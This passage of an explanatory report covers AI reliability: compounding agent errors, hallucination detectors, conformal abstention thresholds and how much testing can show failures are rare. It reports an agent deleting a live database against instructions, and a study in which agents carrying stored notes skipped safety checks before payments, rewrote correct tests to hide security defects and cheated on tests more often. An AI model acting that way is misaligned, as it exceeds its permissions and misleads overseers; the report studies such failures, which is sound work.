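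Accuracy and reliability are also measured in different units, so it is fairer to compare how much of each one's gap to a perfect score was closed. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the error rate on GAIA halved, from 47.5% to 23.8%, while the reliability gap shrank by about a fifth, from 0.22 to 0.18. The main finding still holds, though people choosing an agent will learn more from the separate scores than from the average.

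In *New Paper*, a blog post about the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they could be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective. Very high accuracy might make the other properties unimportant, although they think high-stakes work without supervision would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. Reliability could also be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their data would have reached perfect reliability in three years, but they doubt that projection because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

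### Errors over many steps

Small error rates matter more when an agent works through a long task. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing $n$ steps without an error is $p^n$:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

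Real agents can do better than this because they notice and repair some of their mistakes. If an agent with 99% success per step repaired half its errors, its chance of finishing 100 steps would rise from 37% to 61%. Kirgis (2025) presented an analysis of 2,184 agent runs in which agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could check a candidate solution. Part of that difference may arise because tasks with checkable answers are easier.

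Errors also cluster. Suppose an agent never fails on nine tasks out of ten but gets each step right only 90% of the time on the tenth. Its average success rate is still 99% per step, yet it completes about 90% of its 100-step tasks.

Other agents do worse than the formula predicts because their error rate grows as they work. Inaccuracies too small to count as failures build up in the text that the model reads before each step. If the error rate rose steadily from 1% at the first step to 3% at the hundredth, the chance of finishing would fall to about 13%. Microsoft's Bing chatbot became erratic in long conversations in 2023, so the company limited their length. Some mistakes also cannot be undone. In 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

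### Habits carried over from stored notes

Many agents now keep notes between sessions so that users need not repeat instructions. These notes are another condition that can change an agent's behaviour on an unrelated task. In *The Memory Trap* (November 2026), Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues tested what happens when an agent brings a habit from trivial work to a serious decision.

The researchers first gave agents minor coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note for future use. They then loaded the note into a new session with a high-stakes simulated task. In one such task, the agent had to make a $1.2 million payment run, and a check would have shown a problem with the account. A model judge rated the chores at a median of 2 out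 of 10 for stakes and the later tasks at 9.

Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With the notes, Sonnet skipped the check in 66–81% of runs and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the type of task. The behaviour spread from coding to everyday matters, and the agents also skipped safety checks they could have run without interrupting the user.

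Of 599 notes that the researchers rated, 93% gave wider permission than the user had. Better notes would only partly prevent unsafe actions. When the researchers loaded the original conversation instead of the notes, the two models still took unsafe actions in 10–60% of runs, although the transcript showed that the user had been talking about a minor chore. A note's breadth did not consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely, so reading the notes would not be a sufficient check.

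In a similar carry-over, agents that had correctly updated out-of-date tests in earlier sessions later rewrote correct tests that had caught real faults. In 27 cases with security defects, three of the models hid the defect in 77–80% of runs with notes and in at most 15% without memory. One rewritten test passed code that let a user with an unknown role delete data.

The researchers built the simulated scenarios to provoke harmful behaviour, and most of the models came from Anthropic, so the percentages do not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The effect also varied between models. On a separate set of coding tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating, notes from legitimate test repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but raised Claude Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%.

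## Detecting doubtful answers, declining to answer and looking things up

When a model's answers change from run to run, that is a warning sign. Software can ask the same question several times and withhold the answer if the answers disagree. Developers can also train a detector on the model's internal values, set a confidence threshold with a statistical guarantee, or have the model look an answer up instead of recalling it.

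### Agreement between samples

Comparing answers word by word would find disagreement almost everywhere, because "50 mg" and "The dose is 50 milligrams a day" are different strings. Semantic entropy compares meanings instead. Farquhar and colleagues at the University of Oxford set out the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The software samples ten answers to one question, and a language model checks them in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, then:

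$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Suppose a doctor asks for the rare-disease dose, and six of the ten answers amount to 50 mg, three to 5 mg and one to 25 mg:

$$-(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 1.30 \text{ bits}$$

The score ranges from 0 bits, when all ten answers have the same meaning, to 3.32 bits, when all ten have different meanings. A hospital that withheld every answer scoring above 0.5 bits would withhold this one, but would let through an answer on which nine out of ten samples agreed. The software splits longer texts into single claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and has the model answer those questions from scratch.

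Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording and 0.70 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. Some false alarms came from the grouping step, which in one example treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service began.

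The method misses errors that the model repeats, as Farquhar warned when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work. Ten samples of "50 mg" have an entropy of zero whether the dose is right or wrong. A model that gives "50 mg" a probability of 0.92 will produce that answer in all ten samples 43% of the time. In a pilot test with Llama 3 8B, *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of hallucinations were identical in all ten samples.

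In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that kept the same meaning in all 16 answers to a question from errors that varied. Semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36–0.54 on the repeated ones, which is no better than guessing. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so as models grow, a larger share of their errors is the kind that semantic entropy can't detect.

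A second model can help detect repeated errors, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating one. Tan and colleagues trained a detector that also used a second model's internal values as it processed the answer. This raised the score on repeated errors in every test, for example from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

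In long answers, one false statement can make the next one look more certain. A model that has written a false year of birth may go on to give a school and a graduation date that fit it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first unsupported claim in a run with those straight after it, in four Qwen3 models. There were nearly four times as many later claims, and their semantic entropy was 28–34% lower. Someone who checked only the claims flagged for high entropy would tend to find the first error and miss the ones that followed from it.

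Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times the computation of one. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces this computation with a small classifier that estimates the semantic entropy from the network's internal values. Because the classifier estimates the same quantity, it should miss much the same errors.

### Signals inside the network

A model's internal values can also show, before it answers, whether it has any facts about a subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal values into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active for names the model had facts about, such as LeBron James, and another for names it had no facts about, such as the misspelt "Michael Joordan" or an invented basketball player called Wilson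 Brown. The same two features distinguished known from unknown names of players, films, cities and songs.

When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, the 2-billion-parameter model declined almost every question in a set about unfamiliar names, as well as one about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the "known" feature, the model invented details about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The "unknown" feature appears to work by weakening the link between a name and the attention heads that retrieve facts about it. The researchers found both features in the pretrained model, yet the features also controlled refusals in the assistant version, which suggests that post-training used a signal that already existed. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

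A model can recognise a name but lack the requested fact. In the dosing example, the drug is well known and only its use in the rare disease is obscure, so the "known" feature would probably be active and the model would answer. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predicted wrong answers directly, and the best one in a small Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.73.

Training a detector on labelled examples worked better than semantic entropy. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude used web search to label each detail as supported or not. The researchers then trained a detector to predict these labels from the writing model's internal values, so that it could flag an invented detail as the model wrote it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the detector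 scored 0.90, against 0.71 for semantic entropy. On medical questions that were not in its training data, it scored 0.91 against 0.60. It also did well on mathematics, although it was trained on details such as names, dates and citations.

These are good scores, but the detector would still miss many invented details in a hospital. With its threshold set to flag 10% of correct details, it caught about 70% of the invented ones. If a set of discharge letters contains 1,000 details and 50 are invented, it would catch about 35, miss 15 and raise 95 false alarms. The detector is also not designed to catch errors that combine two real things wrongly, such as a real dose paired with the wrong disease. The labels were imperfect too. When the researchers planted errors in accurate text, their labelling method found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details.

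Detectors often fail on material unlike their training data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined a leading detector that scored 0.73 on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses based on supplied texts. One of the three tasks in RAGTruth was turning structured data into prose, and most responses to it contained hallucinations. A rule that flagged every response to that task scored 0.71. When the researchers trained several detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on a different question set, the scores fell to about 0.5.

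A newer training method avoids some of these shortcuts. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the detector to predict whether that word was right. They paired both correct and wrong answers with each word equally often, so an answer's length or style did not help the detector predict whether the word was right. After training on one set of trivia questions, detectors for three small models scored 0.68–0.74 on a second set, but only 0.57–0.68 on a third set about obscure subjects.

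Broader training data may be the best remedy. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one kind of falsehood were almost perfect on that kind but failed on some others, including statements made to please the user. A detector trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them. This may also be why the detector from Obeso and colleagues, which was trained on varied long texts, worked in medicine. A hospital would still need to test any detector on its own questions, especially the unusual ones.

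### Thresholds with a guarantee

Each of these detectors produces a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be before the user sees the answer. Conformal methods choose the cut-off from test data and attach a statistical guarantee to it. Suppose a hospital collects $n$ questions with known answers, as similar as possible to the ones its doctors will ask. It runs the model on them and records each answer's confidence score. Let $W(t)$ be the number of wrong answers that score at least $t$. The hospital then uses the lowest threshold for which:

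$$\frac{W(t) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

The chance that the next question gets a wrong answer is then at most $\alpha$, provided the question comes from the same source as the test questions. The added 1 in the numerator counts the new question as an error. With 999 test questions and a limit of 5%, the hospital can accept up to 49 wrong answers above the threshold. The guarantee holds for any model and any score, but with a poor score the system has to decline more often.

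The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes it as a bound on the joint probability of answering and being wrong. A system that answers 20% of questions and gets 5% of all questions wrong meets a 5% limit, even though a quarter of its answers are false. The guarantee also depends on how accurately the test answers were marked. Some methods count an answer as correct if it is close enough in meaning to a reference answer, so incomplete or misleading answers can be marked correct.

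Rare cases get little protection because the guarantee is an average over all questions. If 1% of a hospital's questions are about rare diseases, the system could get every one of them wrong and use only a fifth of its 5% error allowance. About ten of the 999 test questions would be about rare diseases. The hospital could set a separate threshold for them, but the formula then needs at least 19 test cases for a limit of 5%, even if none produces an error. A limit of 0.1% needs at least 999, more than the hospital could collect for many rare diseases.

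The guarantee can also lapse when the questions change substantially, for example after a new drug comes into use. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) acknowledges this, and also that accuracy for one group of users may be well below the target. Its method removes doubtful claims from an answer instead of withholding the whole answer. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) found that sampling answers that already met the standard was more useful than removing claims, particularly where claims depended on one another. Neither approach overcomes the storage limit that Guo and Li proved, which makes an efficient model give some falsehoods exactly the same confidence as facts.

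### Answering from documents

Retrieval avoids the storage limit by keeping the facts outside the model. A search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends a pre-approved set of sources, which makes it safer for the system to decline to answer when those sources contain no evidence.

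When a model looks up an answer, the search may miss the right passage, or the model may misread or ignore the passage it is given. These failures need different remedies. If the search succeeds for 95% of questions and the model then answers correctly 97% of the time, about 92% of answers are both right and supported. A better model can't raise that figure above 95% without a better search. When the search fails, the model may also guess from memory. To find out which step is at fault, a hospital can rerun the questions that went wrong with the right document supplied by hand, and count any remaining errors as reading errors.

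RAGTruth measures reading errors in this way, because the models had the source text in front of them. According to Dubanowska and colleagues, human annotators found hallucinations in these shares of responses:

| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a text | 46% | 22% |
| Answering questions from supplied passages | 52% | 52% |
| Turning structured data into prose | 86% | 88% |

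Both are small models from 2023 and 2024, so these results are not estimates for current models. They do show that supplying the right text is not enough. A familiar answer can override the supplied one, as it did in the experiments with redefined words and altered images.

Legal research products have to get both steps right. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that answer from legal databases. Depending on the product, between 17% and 33% of responses contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. GPT-4 without a legal database did worse. In one answer, LexisNexis's product presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the US Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The case it relied on was real, so a lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed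 the error. The products have since changed, but the problem is general. Fraunhofer IKS's *LLM Hallucination Detection and Interpretability* warns that large collections of vetted documents may still contain outdated, incomplete or biased material.

### Storing more facts or recognising the gaps

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that models have become much more accurate on simple factual questions answered without tools, but may not have become much better at recognising which ones they will get wrong. It suggests that models may never be able to completely separate their true answers from their false ones.

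As a rough check, Artificial Analysis' figures show that wrong answers fell from 37% of all questions for GPT-5.5 to 12% for Claude Fable 5.2. If Claude Fable 5.2 had declined the same share of the questions it didn't get right as GPT-5.5 did, it would have answered 18% of all questions wrongly. By this estimate, 19 points of the 25-point fall came from getting more questions right and 6 from declining more of the rest. The split is approximate because the two models come from different developers and took different versions of the test.

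Good calibration alone does not show which answers are wrong, since a model could state 60% confidence in every answer and be right 60% of the time. Yona and colleagues found that published detectors mostly have an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5% of questions, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%, and this share fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

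Real models show a similar trade-off. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, most leading models answered nearly everything and made many errors, while the more cautious ones also withheld many correct answers. No model came close to avoiding both problems. The paper also cites work in which researchers trained models to confess misconduct, which taught them to admit deliberate rule-breaking but did not carry over to hallucinations.

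Yona and colleagues propose that models should give uncertain answers with a suitable warning instead of withholding them. They call this faithful uncertainty, and treat it as one part of metacognition, the ability to recognise one's own uncertainty and act on it. They measure a model's underlying confidence in an answer by sampling again:

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of new samples that contradict the answer}}{\text{number of new samples}}$$

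In the dosing example, four of the ten samples contradict "50 mg", so the confidence is 0.6. A faithful response, such as "Possibly 50 mg, but check", would lead a reader to think the answer is about 60% likely. Leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 means that a model's wording is unrelated to its confidence and 1 means a perfect match.

This goal is easier to reach than perfect detection because the wording only has to match the model's own uncertainty, not the facts. That is also its main weakness in critical work, since a model that gives the wrong dose in all ten samples counts as faithful if it sounds certain. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them.

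The strongest objection they consider is that models may already contain a signal of truth which better detectors could find. They doubt that one signal covers every obscure fact. Some results support the objection more than the paper acknowledges. It describes an AUROC of 0.95 as far above any reported method for questions that depend on knowledge, but Obeso and colleagues had already reached 0.98 on trivia questions with Llama 3.3 70B. However, their detector was trained on questions from the same collection. On SimpleQA, whose questions are harder, using such detectors to cut hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. Bhandari and colleagues' low scores on obscure subjects are further reason to doubt that one signal is enough, although their models were small.

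Another objection is that users prefer confident answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a warning can apply to a single date or line of code and leave the rest of the answer as it is. They also respond to the worry that their proposal would draw effort away from making models more accurate, arguing that the two aims work together.

The argument still applies to models with search tools. An agent has to decide whether its stored information is good enough or it needs to search, and what to do when a web page contradicts that information. The paper cites several studies in which search agents looked up far more than they needed to. Tests that mark only the final answer can't reveal this weakness while the search works, because a good search engine can make up for it.

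### Choosing how many errors to accept

Whichever detector a hospital uses, raising the threshold removes wrong answers and correct ones together. The simulation by Yona and colleagues gives a curve for this trade-off. Of 1,000 questions, the model would get 750 right and 250 wrong if it answered them all. Using the score distributions from the paper's appendix, a threshold of $t$ between 0 and 1 leaves:

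$$\text{correct answers} = 750\,(1 - t^{1.8}), \qquad \text{wrong answers} = 250\,(1-t)^{1.3}$$

The cost of an error determines the best point on the curve. Applied to these distributions, the earlier threshold rule, $p > L/(1+L)$, gives:

| Penalty for an error, L | Chance of being right must exceed | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Net score if it answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
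| 0 | 0% | 750 | 250 | 0 | 750 | 750 |
| 1 | 50% | 723 | 200 | 77 | 523 | 500 |
| 3 | 75% | 527 | 99 | 374 | 230 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | 84 | 7 | 909 | 21 | −1,500 |

At a penalty of 1, where one error cancels one correct answer, declining hardly matters. At a penalty of 9, the system should decline nine questions out of ten, and even then one in 13 of its answers is wrong. At a penalty of 99, it should answer almost nothing. No threshold will make this system useful to a hospital with that penalty, which needs a better detector or a reliable source to look things up in.

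Declining can also do harm, which the table leaves out. *UtilityBench* (2026) includes a cost, $C_R$, for declining a question that deserved an answer. For such questions, its formulas imply that the system should answer when:

$$p > \frac{L - C_R}{1 + L}$$

A doctor who can ask a pharmacist nearby loses little when the system declines, so $C_R$ is close to zero and, with a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, the system should answer only if it has at least a 90% chance of being right. An ambulance crew with nobody to ask may lose much more. If declining does them as much harm as three correct answers do good, the required chance falls to 60%, and the same system should give them about 690 correct answers and 170 wrong ones.

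## How much testing can show that failures are rare

A hospital that has chosen a detector and a threshold still needs to know how often the finished system gives a wrong answer. If nobody has seen it fail, that is much stronger evidence that failures are rare after 100,000 questions than after 100. But no feasible test is long enough to demonstrate failure rates as low as aviation requires.

### The rule of three

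Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each use, independently of every other use. The chance that it gets through $n$ uses without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below some limit, a tester needs a clean run so long that a system at the limit would manage it only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

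Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 30,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 10,000.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Failures at that rate, with a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 a day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 a day |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 every 2.7 years |

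A well-known aviation target is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously.

People ask language models billions of questions a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026). With a billion questions a day, a failure rate of one in a million would produce a thousand daily failures.

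Most published tests are far too small to support claims like these. A perfect score on the 26 airline tasks in the Princeton study would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 11%. A system also has to fail much less often than the claimed limit to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. A single failure raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the tester would need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

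Software can produce 30,000 answers quickly, but somebody has to mark them. At two minutes each, that would take a pharmacist 1,000 hours, and 300,000 answers would take 10,000. If markers notice only a share $d$ of the errors, the limit becomes $3/(dn)$. A pharmacist who catches 80% of wrong doses and finds none in 30,000 answers has shown that the rate is below about 1 in 8,000.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

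Two papers from 1993 are the classic statements of this problem. One is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA. It considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce the first failure.

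Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from published data on a program whose failure rate had fallen as engineers removed six bugs. They projected that the program would reach the target failure rate once 23 bugs had been removed, but that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. It would take this long because the most frequent faults show up first, leaving rarer ones that take longer to find.

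Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer with no earlier information about the failure rate, the chance that a system with $t_0$ failure-free hours behind it will run for another $t$ hours is:

$$P(\text{no failure for another } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

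After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires observing a billion failure-free hours first.

A good development method provides less evidence that failures are rare than its users tend to assume. If a method has produced ten successful systems in ten attempts, the same kind of reasoning gives the next system an 11 in 12 chance of success. Mathematical proofs can help, but they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

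These results still allow for measurement in some cases. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A model that answers occasional questions is closer to this than to a flight computer, which takes ten or more inputs a second. But Butler and Finelli also warned that checking an output can take much longer than producing it, and checking is the slow part with a language model.

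### The integrity levels of IEC 61508

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets four safety integrity levels (SILs). The standard has two sets of targets, which are easy to confuse. The contents list published by the IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, shows one table for functions in low-demand use and another for functions in high-demand or continuous use. An emergency shutdown is a low-demand function, so its target is a probability of failure each time it has to act. For a function in constant use, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. The rule of three shows how much clean testing each limit would need:

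| Level | Low demand: chance of failure must be below | Failure-free demands | Continuous use: failures per hour must be below | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in a million | 3 million (342 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,000 years) |

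Testing can therefore show that a system meets even the strictest low-demand limit, but not the continuous-operation limits above SIL 1 unless many copies run at once. The standard also has requirements for how engineers design and check a system, so a test without failures is not enough to qualify for a level. According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidelines for the British nuclear industry told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

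### What breaks the sum for language models

The rule of three assumes that test questions resemble real ones, that failures are independent, and that the system stays the same. All three assumptions are doubtful for language models.

Small changes in wording can affect a model's failure rate more than a tester might expect. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the models being tested. Rewording one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, raised the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would comply from about one in a million to 19%. The experiment looked at harmful answers rather than false ones, but a medical test has the same weakness if its questions are all in tidy sentences and doctors type in abbreviations.

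Testing only one answer to each question also misses rare failures. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The model's most probable answer complied with the request in 1.6% of cases, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one did in 74% of cases.

A test provides less evidence when failures tend to occur together. Suppose a tester writes 300 questions and has software reword each one 100 times. If a model that gets one version wrong tends to get them all wrong, the 30,000 trials provide little more evidence than 300 independent ones, and a perfect score supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

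Checking two systems against each other has a similar problem. If each is wrong on 1% of questions and the errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 in 10,000. If the second makes the same mistake on a tenth of the questions the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 1 in 1,000. That much overlap is realistic, since it was 9.6% for the persistent errors of one pair of models in an earlier section. Ordinary software shows the same effect. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

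Leaked test questions inflate a model's score because it may have memorised the answers. If half of 30,000 questions were in the training data and the model recites those answers, only the other 15,000 test how it handles new questions, and the upper limit on its failure rate doubles to 1 in 5,000. The test is even less informative if the leaked half contains most of the hard cases.

Direct evidence shows that leakage happens and can raise scores. Earlier sections mentioned agents that could find GAIA's answers online, and models that did better on test questions planted in their training data as the pressure to memorise grew. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, though the leading models of the time lost little. A high score on a public test therefore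 does not prove leakage, and the best way to check for it is to test the model on new, equally hard questions. A hospital should keep its own test questions private and replace any it has sent to an outside provider.

Updates can invalidate the whole test record. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested and may no longer hold when the model, the prompt, a tool or the workflow changes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, so failure-free hours from before a fix cannot simply be added to those after it. A hospital that rents a model may not know when to restart its count of failure-free hours.

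### Sampling from a model biased towards failure

Testers can reach lower failure rates by making failures common on purpose and then correcting for it. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The tester draws $k$ answers, $x_1$ to $x_k$, from a biased model $q$ that fails more often than the real model $p$, and gives each failure a weight equal to the ratio of its probabilities under the two models:

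$$\text{estimated failure rate} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it is not. Suppose the biased model fails in 100 of 1,000 answers, and each of those failures is 100,000 times less probable under the real model. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need a million answers, on average, to produce one failure.

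Angell and colleagues built their biased models by steering. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal values on harmful and safe examples, then added it to the model's internal values during writing. Steering too hard produces text that the original model would almost never write, which makes the estimate erratic. They therefore blended the steered model with the original, or steered only the first few tokens, and set these options automatically using a tenth of the requests. On tests of misuse and misalignment, their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to reach matching estimates. They could measure rates of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 answers.

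They also measured hallucination on 20 leading questions in two small models. The method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, but the gain was smaller than for sycophancy because hallucinations were not rare on those questions. The method needs access to the model's parameters and a reliable judge of each answer. If the steered model seldom produces the kind of failure that the real one does, a thousand samples may contain none and give a false sense of safety.

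Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe a method that needs only the model's text. They studied a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, and counted very hard-to-read passages as the rare event. Their program cuts a story at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It always keeps the new version if it is harder to read, but only sometimes if it is easier, so over many rounds the stories become harder to read. The program repeats this with increasingly strong biases towards hard-to-read text, then combines all the samples and reweights them to recover the original probabilities.

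With about 400 million tokens for each method, the biased search measured probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. Some estimates at the far extreme are rough, because they still shifted considerably when the researchers doubled the length of the run. The search also needs a score that rises gradually towards the failure. Reading difficulty does this, but a dose is usually either right or wrong, so the score wouldn't show whether the search was getting closer to a failure. Dorman and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a substitute score that varies smoothly, and nobody has shown a good one for factual errors.

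### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

A developer may want to know how bad the worst of 100,000 questions will be after testing only 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, answer this by extending the trend among the worst questions already seen. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test question, estimate the probability $p$ that the model fails on it.
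2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln(1/n) = a\psi + b$, where $1/n$ is the share of questions that score at least $\psi$.
4. Put a larger $n$ into the line, read off the score and convert it back with $p = e^{-e^{-\psi}}$.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. In an invented example, each tenfold increase in the number of questions raises the highest score by 0.5:

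| Number of questions | Score of the worst one | Chance that the model fails on it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 (tested) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several Claude models. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all their settings, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time.

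Accuracy to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether a problem deserves attention, but it is too coarse to certify a medical device. Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful text, which is easy to compute, instead of judging whole answers. The largest extrapolation was a thousandfold. The forecast covers only questions of the same kind as those in the test, so a disease that never comes up in testing does not affect the forecast.

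### Stress tests and gradual release

Engineers speed up tests of a metal part by loading it more heavily than normal use would. Pan and colleagues suggest equivalents for AI systems, such as running more tasks, feeding in corrupted or hostile inputs, and making tools fail. These tests are good at finding weaknesses, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such testing could measure software reliability, because software has no clear counterpart to load. A model that copes with badly garbled questions may still fail on a plain one, so passing a harder test doesn't imply that it would pass an easier one, as it does for a metal part under load.

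A tester can use a stress-test result to help estimate the overall failure rate if they know how often the stressful condition arises in real use. Suppose a dosing tool fails on 1% of questions about patients who take two interacting drugs, and these make up 5% of real questions. Those failures add 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate, or 1 failure in every 2,000 questions. The 5% figure has to come from records of real use, which a new product doesn't have.

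Gradual release can supply enough real uses to test for rare failures. If a service with a million uses a day opens to 1% of its users, it collects about 300,000 uses in 30 days. If reviewers checked every answer and found no failures, the result would support an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the failure rate. If they checked a random tenth and found none, the limit would be 1 in 10,000. The pilot also exposes real people to failures, about 30 of them if the rate is 1 in 10,000. Pan and colleagues therefore advise restricting early use to tasks in which a person confirms the result, and blocking irreversible actions until the controls have been shown to work.

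### What 270 million driverless miles can show

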